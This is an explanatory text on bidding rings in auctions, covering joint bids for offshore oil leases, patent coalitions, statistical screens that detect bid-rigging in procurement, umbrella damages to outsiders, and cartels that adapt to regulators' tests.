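Sellers' records usually contain the bids, the bidders' names and the result, but not what the item was worth to anyone. Economists who have only these records must infer from the bids whether the bidders colluded. Lawful joint bids are easier to study because the bidders declare them.

### Joint bids for offshore oil

Oil companies of any size could legally bid together for federal leases off Texas and Louisiana until late 1975, when Congress barred the eight largest private companies from bidding with each other. In *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, Hendricks and colleagues study 1,260 tracts that received bids in first-price auctions between 1954 and 1970. The highest bid on a tract averaged $6.2 million in 1982 dollars, while the reserve price was only about $75,000, so companies could have saved a great deal by not competing.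 Yet only 18.6 per cent of bids by the 12 most active companies were joint, and most of those involved just two of the 12.

This is puzzling, since oil leases have common values, which should make collusion easier because it doesn't matter which member gets the lease, and members can pool what they know about the geology. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that some companies stayed out of rings because of the winner's curse. When bidders have different estimates of a common value, the winner tends to be the one whose estimate is too high, and a bidder who ignores this will lose money.

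Suppose two companies each have an estimate that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and the oil is worth the sum of the two estimates. There is no reserve price, but the winner must spend 10 on drilling. A company with an estimate of 6 expects its rival's to be 5 on average, so the oil seems to be worth 11. But the company wins only if its rival's estimate is lower than 6. The rival's estimate then averages 3, so the oil is worth 9 on average, which is less than the cost of drilling. Companies with estimates below 6.67 therefore don't bid.

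A company with an estimate of 10 is sure to win. It expects oil worth 15, spends 10 on drilling and bids 2.22 in equilibrium, leaving a profit of 2.78. If the two companies pooled their estimates and shared the profit equally, they would pay nothing for the lease and make 5 on average. The company's half would be 2.5, which is less than 2.78, so it would rather compete. Any company with an estimate above about 9.4 would also prefer to compete, while one with an estimate of 5 would earn 0.63 from the partnership and nothing from competing.

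A knockout would give more to the company with the higher estimate. In this example, a company with an estimate of 10 would expect 2.92 from a ring that used a knockout, which is enough for it to join. But if low estimates were more common, so that the chance of an estimate below x was √(x/10), it would expect 2.08 from the ring, less than the 2.34 it would expect from competing. Hendricks and colleagues find that rings are hardest to form when companies are pessimistic about a tract, drilling is expensive and there are few potential bidders.

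The oil companies mostly shared tracts equally. According to Mobil testimony quoted in the 2003 version of the paper by Hendricks and colleagues, each partner named the most it would bid for a tract, and the highest figure became the group's bid. Partners who thought this was too much could drop out or take a smaller share. A partner who outbid the group usually had to offer the others equal shares in the tract, so nobody gained by pretending not to be interested.

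A company's refusal to collude might lead its rivals to think it had good news about a tract. They would then bid more, so refusing would no longer be worthwhile. Hendricks and colleagues prove that this effect can keep companies in a ring when values are purely common. But the agreements usually covered 25 to 50 tracts, so rivals could infer little about any one tract from a refusal.

The table shows how often the 12 companies bid jointly. The first column gives the number of them that bid on a tract or a nearby one.

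| Likely bidders among the 12 | Tracts | Average highest bid | Share of their bids that were joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74 | $2.3 million | 3% |
| 3 | 130 | $2.4 million | 8% |
| 4 | 136 | $2.9 million | 14% |
| 6 | 52 | $4.5 million | 20% |
| 9 | 132 | $8.0 million | 21% |
| 12 | 65 | $21.8 million | 24% |

Joint bids were rarest on the least promising tracts, as the theory predicts. The pattern isn't conclusive, because a company with 11 potential partners has more chances to find a partner than a company with only one. But a ring of all the likely bidders should be easier to organise when there are only two or three.

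Hendricks and colleagues also consider two other explanations. One is that companies avoided joint bids for fear that the government would reject them as uncompetitive, but it rejected 1.8 per cent of the joint bids that were highest for their tract, compared with 7.9 per cent of the highest solo bids. The other is that partners used their meetings to coordinate solo bids elsewhere, but the 2003 version of the paper finds no sign that bidding together in one area made companies less likely to compete in another.

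### When joint bidding creates value

At best, the rings described so far move money from the seller to the bidders without waste. With common values, a ring can do better because pooling information leads to better decisions. In the example, two companies with estimates of 6 would each stay out, although the oil is worth 12. A company with an estimate of 8 would beat a rival with an estimate of 1 and then spend 10 to extract oil worth 9. Partners who pooled their estimates would avoid both mistakes.

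Pooling raises the average combined gain of the companies and the seller from 1.48 to 1.67. But the seller's own gain falls from 0.62 to zero, so she would object unless she could recover some of that loss through a reserve price. In practice, joint bidding also lets companies spread their money over more tracts, which matters because only 39 per cent of the tracts sold were productive.

Another argument for joint bidding applies to goods that several buyers can use at once. *Patent Auctions and Bidding Coalitions* (Asker, Baccara and Lee, 2021) treats patents as club goods, which members of a group can share while excluding everyone else. Suppose three manufacturers would each pay 40 to use a patent, and an outside investor would pay 100 to own it. If the manufacturers bid separately for their own use, the investor wins and pays 40. If they bid together, they can offer up to 120, so they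 win and pay 100. The seller receives 60 more, and the patent is put to more valuable use.

If the investor valued the patent at only 10, the same coalition would hurt the seller by lowering the price from 40 to 10. Whether to allow a joint bid therefore depends on whether its members could have won alone.

### Telling collusion from weak demand

A low price at a sale may be due to collusion or weak demand, and a high price for a building contract may be due to collusion or high costs. Researchers therefore look for bidding patterns that competition would be unlikely to produce. They usually study procurement, where the lowest bid wins and the reserve price is the most the buyer will pay.

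One method compares the bids of suspected ring members with those of other firms. Porter and Zona used it in 1993 on highway contracts and found that the two groups bid in statistically different ways. In 1999 they applied it to school milk contracts in Ohio, where three firms with plants around Cincinnati had colluded for 11 years. Milk costs more to deliver over longer distances, so serious bids should rise with distance. The ring's members often bid for contracts far from their plants, and these bids did not rise with distance, which suggests that they weren't meant to win. *Assessment of collusion damages in first price auctions* (Gabrielli and Willington, 2020) summarises these results.

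Porter and Zona estimated that the ring raised prices by 6.5 per cent across the districts within 75 miles of its members' plants, and by about 21 per cent where a member was already the supplier. Gabrielli and Willington used the same data to estimate each firm's costs from its bids, much as Asker estimated the stamp dealers' values. They then calculated what the ring's designated bidder would have bid if the members had competed, and estimated the damage at about 7 per cent. This method works without data from a comparable market that had no ring, but researchers must know who the members were and how they chose the designated bidder.

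A second method, which Bajari and Ye proposed in 2003, tests whether firms' bids are correlated after accounting for everything the firms both know about the contract. If the firms compete and have independent costs, one firm's bid shouldn't help predict another's. Bids are correlated when a ring coordinates them, but also when honest firms buy cement from the same supplier and its price rises without the researcher knowing.

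Firms that appear to take turns winning may not be colluding. A firm that has just won a large contract may have no spare workers, so its costs rise and it loses the next few auctions. In *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2019) therefore compare firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. Under competition, either firm could easily have won, so the two groups should be equally busy on average. If the narrow winners consistently have less work in hand, the firms are probably taking turns by agreement.

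### Missing bids in Japan

In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (2022), Chassang, Kawai and colleagues developed a test that assumes much less about firms' costs and information. They studied about 7,100 first-price auctions that Japanese municipalities held between 2004 and 2018, and about 78,000 that a national ministry held between 2001 and 2006. The average reserve price was about $230,000 in the municipal auctions and $1 million in the ministry's.

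Researchers calculated how far each bid was above or below the lowest rival bid, as a percentage of the reserve price. Many losing bids were within 2 per cent of the winning bid, but surprisingly few were extremely close to it.

This gap is suspicious because it means winners could have charged more. Suppose a firm that bids 100 wins a quarter of its auctions. If it would win just as often by bidding 101, it should bid 101 whatever its costs. Bidding 100 makes sense only if the higher bid would reduce its chance of winning to 24.8 per cent or less, and the reduction must be larger if the firm has costs.

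Chassang and colleagues don't know what chance of winning each firm expected, so they use how often it would actually have won. This is reasonable if firms learn from past auctions, which they can do in Japan because the bids become public after each auction. But the researcher must select auctions using only facts the firm knew before it bid. If the researcher selected only auctions that a firm won, for example, its chance of winning would appear to be 100 per cent.

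The test also checks whether firms could have raised their expected profit by bidding less. In the city of Tsuchiura, bidders won 22.6 per cent of the time between 2007 and 2009. A bidder that cut its bid by 2 per cent while the others kept theirs the same would have won 66.2 per cent of the time. For a firm with costs of 90, cutting its bid from 100 to 98 would have raised its expected profit from 2.3 to 5.3. The same cut would have raised expected profit for any firm with costs below about 97.

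Very high costs could therefore explain why a firm didn't cut its bid, but they would make it harder to explain why the firm didn't raise it. Bidding 100.08 instead of 100 raises the profit on each contract by 3.2 per cent if costs are 97.5, but by only 0.24 per cent if they are 67. An increase of this size would hardly ever have lost a contract in Tsuchiura.

Chassang and colleagues turn this reasoning into an upper limit on the share of bids that could have been competitive. If they consider only bid increases, the limit for Tsuchiura is 87 per cent. It falls to 40 per cent if they also consider bid cuts and assume that firms charge at least 2.5 per cent more than their costs. Both figures are at the 95 per cent confidence level.

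Under the same assumption about costs, 18 of the 30 most active firms in the municipal auctions and 24 of the 30 most active in the national ones made at least some noncompetitive bids. The lowest limit for any of these firms was 71 per cent. Looking only at increases revealed very little in the full samples, probably because those samples mix competitive and collusive auctions.

Several findings link the gap to collusion. The gap was clearer among bids above 90 per cent of the reserve price than among those below 80 per cent. After Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national auctions, the gap disappeared in three of them. Firms in the fourth group, makers of prestressed concrete, initially denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for a while.

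Chassang and colleagues consider various innocent explanations for the gap. If firms simply rounded their bids, there should be a similar gap between the lowest and second-lowest losing bids, but there isn't one. Random mistakes would tend to fill the gap. A firm with little spare capacity has more reason to raise its bid, and one that wants experience has more reason to cut it, so neither explains the whole pattern. The gap might still arise because firms misjudge their rivals, and the test can't distinguish an explicit agreement from tacit collusion.

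The gap is almost the opposite of the closely spaced bids that Marshall and Marx predict for a ring that can only recommend bids. One possible reason is that the Japanese firms met often enough to punish cheats, so the designated winner didn't need another member bidding just behind it. Chassang and colleagues also suggest that rings may have kept their bids apart because regulators were looking for tied and nearly tied bids.

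The test is less useful for sales than for procurement. It relies on the fact that a contractor's costs can't be negative, but there is no upper limit on what a buyer might think a painting is worth, so a researcher would have to assume one.

### Harm beyond the ring

A ring in a first-price auction can also raise the prices that outsiders charge the buyer, because an outsider with fewer serious rivals can bid higher and still expect to win. Suppose three firms have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, a firm with a cost of 0.4 bids 0.6. If its two rivals form a ring and choose one member at random to bid, the firm faces only one serious rival and bids 0.7. It doesn't need to know about the ring, because it can learn from past results how low it has to bid.

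Caoui (2021), in *A Study of Umbrella Damages from Bid-Rigging*, measures how a ring affected an outsider's bids for contracts to supply milk to Texas schools between 1980 and 1992. Nine dairies accused of colluding around Dallas and Fort Worth settled with the state. Pure Milk, the largest outsider, competed against them there but did most of its business around Waco, where prosecutors found no ring. After accounting for contract size, delivery distance and other differences, Caoui finds that Pure Milk bid 6.2 per cent higher when it faced the ring.

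To compare this with the damage the ring itself caused, he estimated firms' costs from auctions in Waco and San Antonio. He then simulated auctions with and without a ring of two firms bidding against one outsider. The result depends on how the ring chose its designated bidder.

| | Ring sends its lowest-cost member | Ring picks a member at random |
|---|---|---|
| Price increase when the ring wins | 4.9% | 6.4% |
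| Price increase when the outsider wins | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| Outsider's damage per contract, as a share of the ring's | 35% | 100% |

An outsider raises its bid less against a ring's lowest-cost member because that member is a tougher rival. The evidence is mixed on which column is closer to the truth. Caoui cites Pesendorfer's earlier finding that the Texas ring made no side payments but still gave most contracts to low-cost members by dividing up the market. That suggests the first column, while Pure Milk's 6.2 per cent is closer to the second. However, that estimate covers all of Pure Milk's bids against the ring, including losing ones, and comes from only 33 auctions.

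The percentages in the last row compare one contract with another. They don't mean that outsiders did 35 to 100 per cent as much damage overall, because the total also depends on how many contracts outsiders won.

The ring also caused waste even if it always sent its lowest-cost member, because that member raised its bid by more than the outsider did and so sometimes lost despite having lower costs. Caoui estimates that this raised the winner's cost by 5.9 per cent, or $2,337 per contract.

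This complicates the case for sealed bids. A ring that survives in a first-price auction can raise the price even when it loses, because outsiders may change their bids in response, which they have no reason to do at an English auction. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that customers who overpay an outsider in this way can claim compensation from the ring. American courts have disagreed with one another on this question.

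### What the tests can miss

All the damage estimates depend on values or costs that nobody observed. Caoui assumes that firms around Waco competed. If they were colluding too, his estimate of how much Pure Milk raised its bids against the Dallas ring is probably too low. Gabrielli and Willington assume that outsiders in Ohio didn't respond to the ring. If they did respond, as Pure Milk apparently did in Texas, their estimate leaves out part of the damage.

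Researchers often check their tests against rings that prosecutors have caught. A test that detects those rings may miss better-organised ones, so finding few rings in other markets wouldn't show that the firms there compete.

Even a fairly accurate test can flag many honest firms if collusion is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 firms belong to rings, and a test flags 80 per cent of those firms and 5 per cent of the others. It will flag 40 colluding firms and about 48 honest ones. Chassang and colleagues reduce this risk by flagging bids only if no plausible costs and information could justify them, though this also misses some rings. A flag still doesn't prove a firm guilty, so such tests are mainly useful for deciding whom to investigate.

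### Rings that know about the test

Competition authorities have begun to use automated tests for collusion. Chassang and colleagues list programmes in Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, but don't report how many rings these programmes have found. The United States announced a strike force on procurement collusion in November 2019, and one of its aims was better data analysis.

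Rings can change their bids once they know what a regulator is looking for. A badly designed test could also help a ring if it could threaten to make a disobedient member look guilty. In *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) argue that regulators can avoid this by using tests that competitive firms will almost certainly pass, whatever their costs and information. A member who leaves the ring and competes will then almost certainly pass, so the ring cannot use the test as a threat. They prove that such tests create no new opportunities for collusion and in some settings make collusion impossible. In an October 2025 *Online Appendix*, Ortner, Chassang and Kawai derive a limit on what firms can earn when they know that a regulator will test their bids.

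Adapting to a test can also hurt a ring. If the losers in Japan bid closer to the winner to fill the gap, each would be giving up a contract it could have won with an even smaller cut to its bid. The ring would then find it harder to keep them in line, and the second part of the test would be more likely to detect it.

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, identified 240 Japanese construction firms whose bids looked collusive. The firms bid in auctions where the contract went to the bidder with the highest score, the ratio of quality to price. If two competing firms have almost the same score, either could have won, so narrow losers and winners should bid the same price on average. Among the suspected firms, narrow losers bid higher prices on average than winners.

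In February 2019 they wrote to 106 of the firms, chosen by randomly assigning groups of firms that often bid together. Each letter explained the test and showed the firm its own results. A test statistic above about 2 usually counts as evidence of collusion. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) report in an earlier draft that the statistic for these firms fell from 8.25 to 1.56 after the letters, while for the firms that received no letter it barely changed, from 5.80 to 5.66. A second test, which compared the scores of firms with nearly equal prices, detected no effect from the letters.

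The firms that received letters probably kept colluding. Their prices did not fall significantly, and the quality of their proposals did not improve. Losing firms more often bid above the reserve price, which guaranteed that they would lose and kept their bids from counting as narrow losses. The earlier draft also found that narrow winners still had less work in hand than narrow losers, as they would if the firms were taking turns.

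Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms were hiding the evidence, and recommend using several tests together. To pass the first test, a ring had to lower the winning price or have its losers bid less convincingly. These firms seem to have done the latter, but a shortage of valid bids is also a well-known warning sign.
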